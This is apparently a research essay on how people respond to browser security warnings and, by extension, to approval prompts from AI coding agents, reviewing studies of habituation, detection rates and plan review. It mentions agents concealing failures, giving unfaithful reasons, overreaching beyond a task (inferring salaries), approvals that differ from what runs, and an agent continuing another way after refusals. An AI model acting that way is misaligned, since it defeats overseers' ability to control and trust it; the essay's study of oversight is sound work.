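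Both browsers take their malware and phishing warnings from a list that Google maintains. The list is almost never wrong, so the share of people who turn back, which was between 77% and 93% in 2013, is close to a detection rate. The SSL rates can't be read this way because nobody knows how many of those warnings came from real attacks.

Telemetry covers only people who agree to share data, about 1% of Firefox users. Akhawe and Felt suspect that these people click through dialogs more readily than others, which would make the true rates lower. The rates also vary for reasons unrelated to the warning's design. The clickthrough rate for Chrome's malware warning ranged from 11.2% to 24.9% depending on the week, possibly because Chrome also warned about well-known sites that had loaded one bad advertisement, and people who trusted those sites may not have believed the warning.

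### Why Chrome users clicked through twice as often

Akhawe and Felt consider several explanations for why people clicked through 70.2% of Chrome's SSL warnings but only 33.0% of Firefox's. One is that Chrome's warning took one click to pass and Firefox's took three. They doubt that this mattered much, since Chrome's malware warning took two clicks to Firefox's one and still had the higher click-through rate. About 85% of the people who reached the last of Firefox's SSL dialogs also confirmed it. With cookie banners, one more click changed the answer far more often. This may be because most people only want to get rid of a cookie banner, while someone who sees a browser warning has already decided to visit the site and will click again to get there.

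Chrome also didn't let people click through the warning on some important sites, such as PayPal and Twitter, when the certificate was wrong. Warnings that people couldn't click through made up 20% of Chrome's SSL warnings and 1% of Firefox's, and the click-through rates exclude them. If people are most careful on such sites, excluding these warnings raises Chrome's rate. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could account for up to 15 points of the 37-point gap between the browsers.

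A third reason is that Firefox by default remembered a site that the user had decided to trust, while Chrome warned again on every visit. If a person meets two sites with bad certificates, leaves the first, and visits the second nine times, Firefox shows two warnings and records one click-through, a rate of 50%. For the same behavior, Chrome shows ten warnings and records nine click-throughs, a rate of 90%. People who see more warnings may also pay less attention to each.

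Google's researchers later attributed between a third and a half of the gap between the browsers to the warnings' design. When they ran a version of Firefox's warning in Chrome for a short time, the adherence rate rose to 44%.

### Signs that people were thinking

A low click-through rate could mean that people read the warnings or that the page scared them off, so Akhawe and Felt looked for evidence that people were paying attention. Chrome's SSL warning named the problem in its main text, and people responded differently to different problems. They clicked through 81.8% of warnings about a certificate from an unknown issuer, 62.8% when the certificate belonged to another site, and 57.4% when it had expired. Firefox named the problem only in its last dialog, where people confirmed between 78% and 88% of the time, whatever the problem was. That dialog also had a box, ticked by default, for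 remembering the site permanently, and 21.3% of the time users took the trouble to untick it to limit what they had allowed.

Other measurements suggest haste. Nearly half of the people who clicked through Chrome's SSL warning did so within 1.5 seconds, while the same share of those who turned back took up to 3.5 seconds. People were also fastest to click through the most common error, the unknown issuer. Akhawe and Felt interpret this as warning fatigue. But because Chrome never remembered a decision, some of these people must have been returning to a site they had already judged safe, and had little reason to spend longer on the warning. People clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of Chrome's SSL warnings, and nobody in the sample opened Firefox's "Technical Details".

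Technical skill didn't make people more cautious. Linux users, who tend to know more about computers, clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users. Linux offers no protection against a fake login page, though it does attract less malware. In the phishing experiment by Egelman and colleagues, Internet Explorer users with more technical experience also tended to ignore the warnings more often, but Firefox users heeded them regardless of experience.

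### The Chrome redesign

Google's team wanted its new SSL warning to help people understand the risk or, failing that, to get them to turn back. Chrome's old warning was 77 words long including its title, took about 18 seconds to read, and used terms like certificates and security credentials. People had answered half of Chrome's SSL warnings within 2.1 seconds, long enough to read about nine words. The new warning had 22 words, starting with "Your connection is not private", and required a much lower reading level.

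To test understanding, the team asked more than 7,500 people one question each while they were trying to reach news sites and other pages. Each question came with a picture of a warning that used the new wording, the old wording or another browser's. One question asked what might happen if the person ignored the error while checking email. The choices were that the computer might get malware or that a hacker might read the email, and the second was correct. With Chrome's old text, 37.7% answered correctly, worse than the 50% that guessing would give, so the old wording was misleading. The new text raised this to 49.2%.

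The other questions showed no clear gain. Asked what a hacker could see if they ignored a warning on Bank of America's site, 18% of people chose bank statements under either wording. Most chose "all of the above", which included documents on their own computer. Under every wording, people rated an attack as more likely on a banking site than on a film site, which is right because a bank is less likely to make a mistake with its certificate.

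The team then tested behaviour by showing four versions of the warning at random to users of Chrome's test releases in the summer of 2014. The new layout had a bright blue button for turning back. The link for going on was plain grey and appeared only after a click on "Advanced".

| Text | Layout | Warnings | Adherence rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 4,551 | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 4,075 | 32.1% |
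| New | New, grey background | 4,633 | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 4,528 | 53.3% |

The new text alone added 1.2 points, a difference small enough to be chance. The new layout added another 26 points. After Google released the grey version to everyone, the adherence rate among ordinary users rose from 37% to 62%. Novelty probably doesn't explain the rise, since most users saw at most one SSL warning a month and the rate was still 61% four months later.

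### Steering without informing

Felt and colleagues call their approach opinionated design. It works much like a cookie banner that highlights "accept all" and puts "reject all" on a second page, but it steers people towards safety. By the test for a deliberate approval, at least 26% of the decisions in the experiment depended on the layout, so many of the people who turned back can't have weighed the risk and decided against taking it.

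Obeying a warning without reading it does little harm when the recommended answer is nearly always right, as it is for malware and phishing warnings. SSL warnings are less clear-cut. The researchers could not tell whether the additional people who turned back had avoided an attack or had failed to reach a harmless site with a faulty certificate. The layout may only have made people more cautious whenever they saw an SSL warning.

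Steering does protect people who would never have read the text. Two participants in the phishing experiment closed Internet Explorer's warning without reading it and tried the link in the email again. They did this four or five times, then gave up, convinced that the websites were broken, so the fake sites got nothing from them. But people protected this way may learn nothing from the warning. Of the participants who heeded the warnings, 32% still believed that the emails came from the real shops and that they would now lose their orders. The same trick would probably have worked on them the next day with a fake site that was not yet on the browser's list.

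Felt and colleagues consider understanding more important than adherence and call the low comprehension scores disappointing. They also worry that some people will miss the "Advanced" link and switch to another browser, as some of Sunshine and colleagues' participants asked to do. They found no complaints about this in Chrome's help centre, though someone who has switched browsers may not report it. Their results don't rule out better explanations, because the team chose brevity over detail. A longer text or a picture of an eavesdropper on the line might have improved comprehension.

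### What people say at the moment of the warning

Telemetry records what people did but not why. In *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (2018), Reeder, Malkin and colleagues surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users as they met real warnings, and asked why they had or had not gone on to the site. The reasons were many and depended on the situation, and no single failure, such as habituation, dominated. Reeder and colleagues concluded that designers now have to deal with a range of smaller misunderstandings.

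Participants in the phishing experiment a decade earlier had given more uniform reasons. All but three of those who ignored a warning said they didn't trust it. One of the three trusted the warning but thought it couldn't be serious because it let them continue. Half of those who saw Internet Explorer's interrupting warning said they recognised it, probably because the browser showed a similar page for expired certificates. Their comments included "Oh, I always ignore those" and "I see them daily". Only 20% of Firefox users recognised their warning, and all the Firefox users heeded it.

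Warnings changed a lot between the two studies, so each may have been accurate at the time. People's explanations are also no better evidence here than for app permissions.

### Herley's defence of people who ignore warnings

If most of the warnings people see are false, ignoring them may be sensible. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, makes this argument about security advice in general. Following the advice protects people from direct losses to attacks but takes effort every day, and Herley argues that this effort is a far greater burden than the losses would be. Certificate errors were his most extreme example because, as far as he could tell, every one was a false alarm.

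The argument resembles the one about reading contracts, and it can be worked in the same way. Suppose that turning back from an SSL warning costs two minutes, the time it takes to find the same information elsewhere. At the $4.48 an hour that McDonald and Cranor assigned to leisure, that is about 15 cents. Suppose also that an intercepted connection costs the victim $100 on average. Turning back is worthwhile if

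chance that the warning is real × $100 > $0.15

which means that at least one warning in about 670 has to be real. If only one in 10,000 is, people who always turn back spend $1,493 worth of time to avoid a loss of $100.

| | 1 real attack, 9,999 false alarms | 1 real attack, 500 false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of always turning back | $1,493 | $75 |
| Loss avoided | $100 | $100 |
| Is turning back worthwhile? | No | Yes |

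The field data fit Herley's argument fairly well. People clicked through least on warnings about malicious downloads, malware and phishing, which were nearly always right, and most where false alarms were common. The Chrome redesign is harder to reconcile with the argument. It almost doubled adherence in the experiment without changing the number of false alarms, and someone who had worked out that a warning wasn't worth heeding should not start heeding it because of a blue button. A defender of Herley could answer that when only 15 cents are at stake, people hardly care either way and take the easiest path. That is plausible, and it would mean that the design determines what people do because the stakes are too low for them to resist it.

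Losses also vary widely around the $100 average, depending on the person and the site. Felt and colleagues mention Syrian internet users who saw SSL warnings when the country's telecom ministry allegedly attacked connections to Facebook. For a dissident, continuing past the warning could lead to prison. For ordinary users, the calculation changes on a bank's website, where a faulty certificate is less likely and an attack would cost more. If one such warning in 1,000 is real and the loss is $1,000, turning back avoids an expected loss of $1 at a cost of 15 cents. It then makes sense to ignore most SSL warnings and heed those on sites that matter. Survey respondents seemed to understand this, but Sunshine and colleagues' participants clicked through on their bank's site almost as often as on the library's.

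Habituation can also carry over to more serious warnings, as it seems to have done for the Internet Explorer users in the phishing experiment. Herley's calculation for certificate errors leaves out this effect. Because of it, Google's team kept the red background for malware and phishing warnings and gave the SSL warning a grey one.

### Fewer false alarms

Herley treats the number of false alarms as fixed, but browser makers can reduce it. Felt's slides, *Improving SSL warnings*, report that many SSL errors came from the user's side, not just from site owners' mistakes and real attacks as Felt had imagined. Google found causes such as a wrong computer clock, antivirus software that inspected the connection, a school's or employer's network, and a Wi-Fi login page. These causes call for different responses. A person with a wrong clock needs to be told to set it, and a warning about attackers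 only teaches that person that such warnings are false.

Akhawe and Felt point to other remedies. A browser can remember the sites that a user has accepted, as Firefox did, so that a harmless site doesn't produce a warning on every visit. It could also compare the certificate it receives with what other computers on the internet see for the same site. This would remove the warnings about unknown issuers, which made up between 38% and 56% of all SSL warnings in 2013. In the example above, even a 56% cut would not be enough, since 4,400 warnings would remain for each real attack and turning back would still cost $657. False alarms would have to fall by about 93% before turning back was worth the cost. Fewer false alarms would also mean that real attacks made up a larger share of the warnings people see, which should make people more likely to believe them.

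Some designers would rather keep the false alarms and have them scare visitors away too, so that site owners lose traffic until they get a valid certificate. Windows Vista's prompts put similar pressure on software companies, with some success. But in the meantime visitors are turned away from safe sites, and many of the causes on Felt's list are beyond a site owner's control. When a site's certificate is known in advance, a mismatch is almost certainly a real problem, so Chrome blocks the page without offering a choice, as it did for one in five of its SSL warnings in 2013.

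## What do these findings predict for people who approve an AI agent's actions?

People who supervise an AI agent are in much the same position as the people in the studies of contracts, banners, phone permissions and browser warnings. They want to get something done, a request interrupts them, and agreeing is the quickest way to continue. The results of those studies can therefore serve as predictions about how people will approve an agent's actions. None of the studies looked at agents, so data on agents can prove the predictions wrong.

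### Five predictions

People will approve almost every request. Participants in the study by Bonné and colleagues allowed 84% of their phone apps' requests, and the rate should be higher for agents. When phone users refused, it was often because they saw no need for the access, whereas most of an agent's requests follow from a task the person has just given it. Anthropic reports a 97% approval rate for Claude Code, which fits this prediction. People will probably refuse more often when an agent asks for things their task doesn't need, as they did with Apple's tracking prompt.

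The detection rate will fall as prompts accumulate, as it did for the students in the app store experiment who always saw the same warning design. The researchers' model of that decline, applied to an agent's prompts, gives a detection rate of 67% after 50 prompts and 35% after 100. The 35% figure is an extrapolation, since the students saw only about 71 warnings on average. The model also leaves out the effect of rest. A decline is a safer prediction than its size. Agents' prompts also look alike, which should speed up the decline. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line.

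Layout will change people's answers, mainly by changing how much work a refusal takes. With cookie banners, hiding "reject all" behind one more click raised acceptance far more than highlighting "accept all" did. So button colour in an agent's prompt should matter little if every answer takes one keystroke. But refusing an agent often takes more than a keystroke, because the person must explain what to do instead or do the work themselves. The agent may also try another route to the same result, so *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that tools let people reject a whole approach as well as a single action. Defaults should matter too, since visitors tended to submit cookie banners without changing the boxes. Most people will probably keep the permission mode their agent starts in, unless it keeps interrupting them.

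If it does, many people will grant broad permission or switch the prompts off. People who clicked through Firefox's certificate warning usually let the browser trust the site permanently, which was the default. Agents ask for approval more often than that warning appeared, so permanent permission saves people more effort. Some users quoted in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* turn on a mode that allows everything because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

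Herley's argument about security advice can be used to estimate when this is rational. Suppose a session has 200 prompts and each takes ten seconds, for a total of 33 minutes. At the $35.86 an hour that McDonald and Cranor used for working time, answering them costs about $20. If one request in 10,000 is unsafe and the person would catch half of those, the prompts prevent one unsafe action in every 100 sessions. They are worth answering only if an unsafe action costs more than $2,000 on average. That is unlikely for an agent that edits a hobby project, but quite possible for one that can reach a company's customer database. People care about more than convenience, though. When Android offered narrower location access, they usually chose it.

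Requests that are rarer and look different will get more scrutiny. In the experiment with pictures of Batman, dismissing routine boxes made people more likely to click through the security message that most resembled those boxes, but not the two that resembled them least. A plan for a whole task, or a request to make a payment, should therefore get a closer look than the two-hundredth command. An unsafe command in the usual format is also rare, but the research on X-ray images suggests that its rarity will make people more likely to miss it.

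Each prediction would be in trouble if a study found the following:

| Prediction | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|
| High approval rates | People refuse routine agent requests as often as phone permissions |
| Falling detection | People catch as many unsafe requests after 100 prompts as after five, with no more false refusals |
| Effects of layout and defaults | Refusals stay the same when refusing takes more work |
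| Broad permission | Most people go on answering every prompt although a standing rule is one keystroke away |
| More scrutiny of unusual requests | People catch the same unsafe action equally often in a familiar and an unfamiliar format |

The last comparison needs the same action in both formats, because plans and line-by-line file changes show people much more than a bare command does. Otherwise, people might reject plans more often simply because they can see what is wrong with them.

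### What makes agents harder to check

Agents make requests much faster than the older systems did. Most Chrome users saw at most one certificate warning a month, and the students in the app store experiment saw about five warnings a day. In a submission to the US standards agency NIST, Anthropic (2026) describes agents that take hundreds of actions per session and expects faster models to leave people even less time for review. If an agent made 300 requests and each took 15 seconds to judge, reviewing them all would take 75 minutes. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* said that clicking every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster". Agents can also start several sub-agents that work in parallel, and another developer said it was impossible to tell what these were doing.

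A second difficulty is that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself, as Hossain and colleagues point out. It may lie in earlier steps. Anthropic gives hypothetical examples of overreach, in which an agent goes beyond the task it was given. In one, an agent barred from the personnel system works out employees' salaries by combining budget documents, public information and offer letters. A careful person could approve opening each document and never see the problem. An agent may also save a false statement in its memory and act on it much later, when the request looks like ordinary reasoning. By contrast, a phone's location prompt at least names the data that the app is requesting.

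The agent may also write the description of its own action. In contrast, browsers write their own warnings about suspicious sites, and phone operating systems write permission prompts, though apps can add explanations, some of which are false. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which agents concealed failures or gave reasons that did not reflect what had driven their actions. Nearly 63% of the practitioners surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had doubted whether an agent was doing what it claimed. Even an accurate description may not be enough. Hossain and colleagues also cite work on "approval laundering", in which the action that runs differs from the one the person approved.

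Unsafe requests should also become rarer as agents improve, which makes them harder to catch. If an agent makes 1,000 requests and 100 are unsafe, the reviewer from the earlier prevalence example catches 46 and lets 54 through. If a better agent makes only 10 unsafe requests in 1,000, the same reviewer catches one and lets nine through. The better agent does less harm, but the reviewer contributes almost nothing to that. A system can therefore become safer while its reviewer's detection rate falls, so neither can be inferred from the other.

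### What makes agents easier to check

People who approve an agent's actions know what task they gave it. Few Windows users could judge whether an installer needed full control of the computer, but someone who asked an agent to fix a spelling mistake can see that it doesn't need to read their email. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 67.3% said they were less likely to grant a request that didn't fit the task. Comparing requests with the task is a useful check against irrelevant ones, but it can't catch harmful ones that fit. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks an agent to delete "all emails from the last month and all emails from a specific person" but means only the emails that belong to both sets. The agent could delete both sets instead, and a prompt asking to delete emails would seem to match the task either way.

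People can also ask the agent questions, which they can't do with a browser warning. One interviewee asks agents, "why do you want to delete this?" and, if the deletion is justified, prefers to do it personally. People may rarely ask, since Chrome users hardly ever clicked "Help me understand" on certificate warnings. The answer also comes from the system whose action is in doubt, and a fluent explanation may reassure people even if it is false. Asking the agent for something checkable, such as a list of the files it would delete, is safer than asking for its reasons.

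Many of an agent's actions can be undone because developers often keep backups or use Git, which stores earlier versions of files. Someone who has given an app their location, by contrast, can't take that data back. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that 0.8% of about a million agent actions appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, a session of 500 actions would contain about four, few enough for a person to consider each carefully. The estimate has weaknesses, since Anthropic's own model classified the actions and often couldn't see what happened afterwards. To ask about only those four, a system would also have to recognise them in advance, and Anthropic concedes that whether an action is consequential often depends on circumstances the model can't see. Undoing an action helps only if someone notices that it went wrong, and restoring a file does not retrieve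 a password the agent has sent elsewhere.

### Fatigue, lost skill or earned trust?

The older research predicts that people will pay less attention to repeated prompts. Mitchell and colleagues claim more broadly that supervising an agent also damages the abilities that supervision requires, or in their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on the "irony of automation", which Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a machine does more of the work, its operators get less practice and know less about what is going on, yet they must still step in when something rare and difficult happens. A developer who lets an agent write all the code may eventually be unable to tell whether a command is dangerous.

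Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. If AI developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them, agents can learn to produce whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim. Website owners can do something similar by hand when they pick the banner design with the highest consent rate.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as people did to search engines and autocomplete. They reply that people only have to evaluate a search result, but have to authorise an agent's action and keep track of a plan as it unfolds. That difference is real, but their evidence of lasting decline comes mainly from developers' own accounts and research on other uses of AI and automation, including an essay-writing study that measured brain activity. This evidence doesn't establish that approving an agent's actions makes people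 worse at spotting unsafe ones.

Rest could help show whether people miss unsafe requests because they have stopped noticing prompts or because they have lost the skill to judge commands. Habituation partly recovers after a break, so people who have only stopped noticing should catch more unsafe requests after a weekend off, while those who have lost the skill should not improve much. If both are happening, fewer prompts would restore attention but not skill, which would need practice at the underlying work.

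Some developers accept that fatigue is a weakness of their own products. Anthropic told NIST that people who get used to clicking through prompts risk "consent fatigue", so that "the control stops providing the check it was designed to provide". The company wants oversight to shift towards reviewing plans and flagging irreversible actions, but would keep approval of single actions where that still helps. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to want fewer prompts, and it argues in its submission that agents lose much of their benefit if people must approve every step.

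People may also approve more because they have come to trust the agent. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users let the agent work without approval more often, but also interrupted it more often. Anthropic attributes the gradual change to "a steady accumulation of trust" and interprets the interruptions as active monitoring. On this view, experienced users no longer check every step but intervene when something goes wrong.

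That is plausible, but the records can't rule out fatigue. People who distrust an agent may stop using it, so the users who remain long enough to have older accounts may be the more trusting ones. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections, or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These interruptions show that people were following the work, but not that they would have stopped an unsafe command.

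A good record also justifies only limited trust. If one request in 100 were unsafe, 300 requests in a row would still all be safe about 5% of the time. The record is even weaker evidence when circumstances change, such as when the agent reads a web page containing an attacker's hidden instructions. To tell trust from fatigue, researchers would have to look at which requests people approve. Someone who has learned what the agent does well should approve more of its familiar actions but still question strange or destructive ones, while a tired person should approve more of both.

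## What has been measured when people approve an AI agent's actions?

The agent studies of 2025 and 2026 only partly test these predictions. Some record thousands of real approvals but can't establish which requests were unsafe. Others plant unsafe requests, but in short sessions that researchers set up.

### A dangerous command in 1,053 coding sessions

Anthropic published the largest experiment in August 2026. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and had them work in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the vendor was interested in one particular prompt. Partway through each session, that prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers refused it, a detection rate of 13.6%, with a sampling error of about two percentage points either way.

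Testers who saw the command early in the session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The model from the app store experiment had predicted a 67% refusal rate after 50 prompts, which was far too high. The students in that experiment knew which permissions were forbidden, whereas the testers had no list to check a command against.

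The pace of the decline was much closer to the prediction. The refusal rate fell from 17% to 5%, which lowers the log odds of refusing by 1.36. The app store model, at 0.027 per warning, predicts a fall of 1.35 over 50 warnings. The match is partly luck, because Anthropic doesn't give the average number of prompts in either group.

Anthropic also doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If the command came at a fixed time, testers who clicked quickly would have seen more prompts by then, so the group that had seen 50 or more would include more of the least careful people. Some of the drop would then come from who was in that group rather than from the effect of seeing many prompts.

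The published figures don't include how often the testers refused safe commands, so the experiment can't show whether they lost the ability to tell dangerous commands from routine ones or just became readier to approve. Suppose that early in the session they refused 3% of safe commands, the share of all commands that people refuse in real use. Their d′ would then be about 0.9. If they still refused 3% of safe commands after 50 prompts, d′ would have fallen to about 0.2, which is close to guessing. But if they refused only 0.5% of safe commands by then, d′ would still be about 0.9, meaning they had become readier to approve without getting worse at telling the commands apart.

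The 13.6% figure could be too low or too high. Anthropic had an interest in a low figure for people, because it published the result in an article announcing that an automated reviewer would replace most prompts by default. The testers were also not working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose if a command wrecked it. A developer with a week of unsaved work might check more carefully. But the figure could be too high because people usually take more care when they know that someone is evaluating them, and because the planted command was clearly dangerous, while harmful commands at work can look as ordinary as `python3 setup.py`.

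### Why other studies found better detection

Two smaller experiments, one by Hossain and colleagues and one by Yan (2026), got much better results from people who approved an agent's actions one at a time. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise a scripted assistant through a simulated day. The assistant sorted the inbox, arranged an airport trip and then wrapped up the trip. Seven of its 18 actions were overreach, such as reading the person's private messages.

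| | Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | Yan, approval of every action | Anthropic's testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20 unpaid volunteers | 34 paid participants | 1,053 paid testers |
| Requests per person | 12 | 18 | More than 50 for some |
| Unsafe requests | 6 of 12 | 7 of 18 | 1 per session |
| What the prompt showed | A short description | A plain description with the data, recipient or amount | A command |
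| Detection rate | 45% | 59.6% | 13.6% |
| False refusal rate | 8.3% | 5.9% | Not reported |

Session length can't explain most of the gap. Testers who saw the dangerous command early had seen few prompts, like participants in the other two studies, and still refused it only 17% of the time. The longer session helps explain the further drop to 5%.

Wording probably doesn't explain most of it either. A shell command is harder to read than a sentence about private messages, but the testers were professionals, the command was clearly dangerous, and Hossain and colleagues' prompt gave little more than a short description.

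The share of unsafe requests is a stronger candidate explanation for the gap. By the earlier prevalence calculation, a reviewer as skilled as the volunteers, with a d′ of about 1.3, would refuse 74% of unsafe requests if half of all requests were unsafe, but only about 1% if one in 50 were. The difference in prevalence is therefore more than enough to produce the gap without any loss of attention. Nobody told the testers how rare dangerous commands were, but each harmless prompt gave them more reason to expect the next one to be harmless. This learning could also explain some of the decline within a session.

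How people understood their task must also matter. In both small studies, people's only task was to judge requests. The volunteers had two practice rounds as reviewers, and Yan's participants began by considering examples of agent actions and how they would want the assistant to handle them. The testers, however, had come to write code, and the prompts interrupted that work. For this reason, laboratory studies of browser warnings give people another task to do.

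No one has varied these conditions one at a time for agents. Hossain and colleagues recommend that later studies vary the share of unsafe requests, because they expect habituation to become the main danger when such requests are rare.

Detection rates also depend on which unsafe requests the researcher chooses. In Yan's study, 34 people were asked to approve every action, and they saw the same kind of prompt each time. Thirty let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do, while 12 let it read private messages and only 7 let it post publicly that they were travelling. The phone call counts as overreach because it went beyond the task, though many people would be glad of it. If the call were excluded, the detection rate would be about 68%. If the study had tested only helpful extras like this, the same people would have seemed careless.

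### What people approve in their own work

People approved 97% of Claude Code's prompts in real use, compared with an earlier figure of 93% cited in *Let the Agent Do It?* The rise could mean that people had become less careful or that the agent was making more sensible requests, but the two figures may not count the same prompts.

Claude Code can write out a plan and ask for approval before it starts. In Anthropic's data, people rejected 39% of these plans, 13 times the rejection rate for single requests. The same users answered both kinds of request, so they don't automatically approve whatever the agent proposes.

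Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, help explain the difference. They interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them from Microsoft, where the researchers work. The developers put a lot of effort into planning with the agent. They asked why it wanted two classes instead of one, broke large tasks into pieces small enough to test, and sometimes wrote the hardest code themselves to show what they meant. Correcting a plan takes less work than correcting finished code, so they had good reason to be demanding at that stage.

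The developers rarely watched the agent while it worked. Most never looked at its reasoning unprompted, and the rest only glanced at it. Several relied on rough cues, such as a run taking too long. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect the tasks were too small to need closer watching. Steering an agent partway through a task was also unreliable, and one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. Permission prompts arrive while the agent is working, when developers are paying the least attention.

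Developers put much more effort into review after the fact, at least for code that mattered. One said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. But developers also took shortcuts, such as treating passing tests as proof that code was correct. Some assumed that the agent had done what its plan described. Carefully reviewing a plan therefore protects less than it seems to, because the agent can depart from it.

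A rejected plan is also weak evidence that someone caught a danger. People may reject a plan because they prefer another approach or because the agent misunderstood them, and rejecting it takes little effort because the agent writes a new one. Plans also contain more to object to than a one-line command.

Many people had stopped answering prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in the mode that skips permission checks. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written their own standing rule allowing some shell commands, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules allowed any command, or anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python script can do almost anything. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had clicked "don't ask again"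 for a shell command or skipped the checks at least once.

Some of these people were probably being sensible. Three of the 18 practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* said they paid less attention when the agent worked in a controlled environment, where it could do little harm. Anthropic's percentages don't distinguish developers who turned off prompts on an isolated test machine from those who did so on a laptop that stored their passwords.

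The same study surveyed 115 practitioners, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the paper calls this an underestimate. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike, and "after that, I stopped caring." Another said that with a three-hour deadline he would read nothing, test the result and ship it.

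These answers are hard to reconcile with a 13.6% detection rate. Developers probably both take more care over their own projects than the testers did over somebody else's and overestimate how careful they are, as people did with privacy policies. The survey can't confirm this, because nobody observed the respondents at work.

The survey does offer evidence on whether people save their attention for risky requests. Of the 107 respondents, 76.6% said they check more carefully when an agent asks to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. More than half said they would never grant an agent full administrator powers. These answers suggest that many approvals are quick because the person has already judged the request routine, much as phone users approved requests they expected and refused those they did not.

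Refusing a request may also achieve less than the person thinks. One interviewee turned down several requests while debugging. The agent eventually stopped asking and continued another way, and he couldn't tell whether it still respected the limits he had set. Detection rates count refusals, so his would be recorded as successes whatever the agent did next.

### Reviewers of agent-written code

*Habituation at the Gate* covers far more decisions than the interviews and a longer period than the experiments. It analyzes 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom assessed at least ten pull requests from agents during 2025, in open-source projects that at least 100 GitHub users had starred. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each reviewer's record to 36.8% in the later half, and from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last tenth.

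These rates look low beside 97% because a reviewer on GitHub can also leave comments without a verdict. In the last tenth, reviewers approved 42.4% of the changes, asked for corrections on 5.6% and only commented on the rest. Reviewers also varied a lot around the average. About half became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest didn't change.

Reviewers also left fewer and shorter comments on specific lines of code. The number per review fell 22%, from 1.01 in the first tenth to 0.79 in the last. The median time between the submission of a change and its review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. The paper considers three explanations: the agents had earned the reviewers' trust, growing workloads had pushed reviewers towards approval, or the reviewers had become habituated. It favours habituation under a growing workload.

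Workload alone is the least convincing explanation for the rise in approval of agents' changes. People clearing a backlog should approve more of everything, but in the same projects, approval of changes written by humans fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. Waiting time runs from submission to review, so it includes hours when nobody was looking, and longer waits are a natural sign of more work. But they had almost no connection with approval.

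The case for habituation rests mainly on the drop in comments. The paper's argument is that reviewers who had simply learned to trust the agents would approve more often but inspect just as closely. However, reviewers mostly comment when something needs fixing, so they will write fewer comments if more of the changes are good. Suppose that they comment only on changes they don't approve. In the first tenth, that was 72.1% of changes, which works out to 1.4 comments per unapproved change. At that rate, the 57.6% they didn't approve in the last tenth would give 0.81 comments per review, close to the actual 0.79. Reviewers do sometimes comment on work they approve, so the assumption is too strong. Still, the estimate shows that the rise in approvals could explain nearly all of the drop in comments, in which case the drop is not separate evidence of carelessness.

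Other results suggest that the rise in approval came more from changes in the reviewers than from changes in the agents. People who reviewed several agents became more approving of Copilot, Devin and Codex by similar amounts, about nine or ten points each. In a statistical model that included both the date and the number of reviews a person had done, the number of reviews accounted for the rise. But all of these agents received updates during 2025, and improvement across the industry would also produce similar shifts. The effects of date and review count are also hard to separate, because both increase together for any one reviewer and the median reviewer had done only 17 reviews.

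The remaining explanations are earned trust and habituation, and the data don't show which is right. Reviewers may also have learned which jobs to give an agent, which would improve the changes even if the agent stayed the same. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing how many of the approved changes later turned out to be faulty. *Habituation at the Gate* doesn't measure this, and it acknowledges that rising approval was rational if the code got better.

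### Careful checks that miss the fault

People can check an agent's work and still miss its faults. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills write six small functions with a coding agent while smart glasses recorded their gaze. Like many developers now, participants judged finished work rather than single requests. For each person, the agent's code was correct for two functions, failed the built-in checks for two, and for the other two contained a silent defect, which the checks didn't catch. The instructions warned that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code.

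Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). Few of the failures came from clicking through. In 65 of the 71 cases the participant did something beyond the required check, such as running the code or asking the agent about it. The trouble was mostly in what they checked:

| Stage reached with a silent defect | Cases |
|---|---|
| All cases | 71 |
| Did more than the required check | 65 |
| Tested something the task's requirements put at risk | 40 |
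| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without such a test, one of them by reading the code.

One task shows how a reasonable check can fail. The agent had to add up a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the provided example or testing a cancelled charge would not reveal the error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In five cases, participants had the evidence on the screen but didn't see what it meant.

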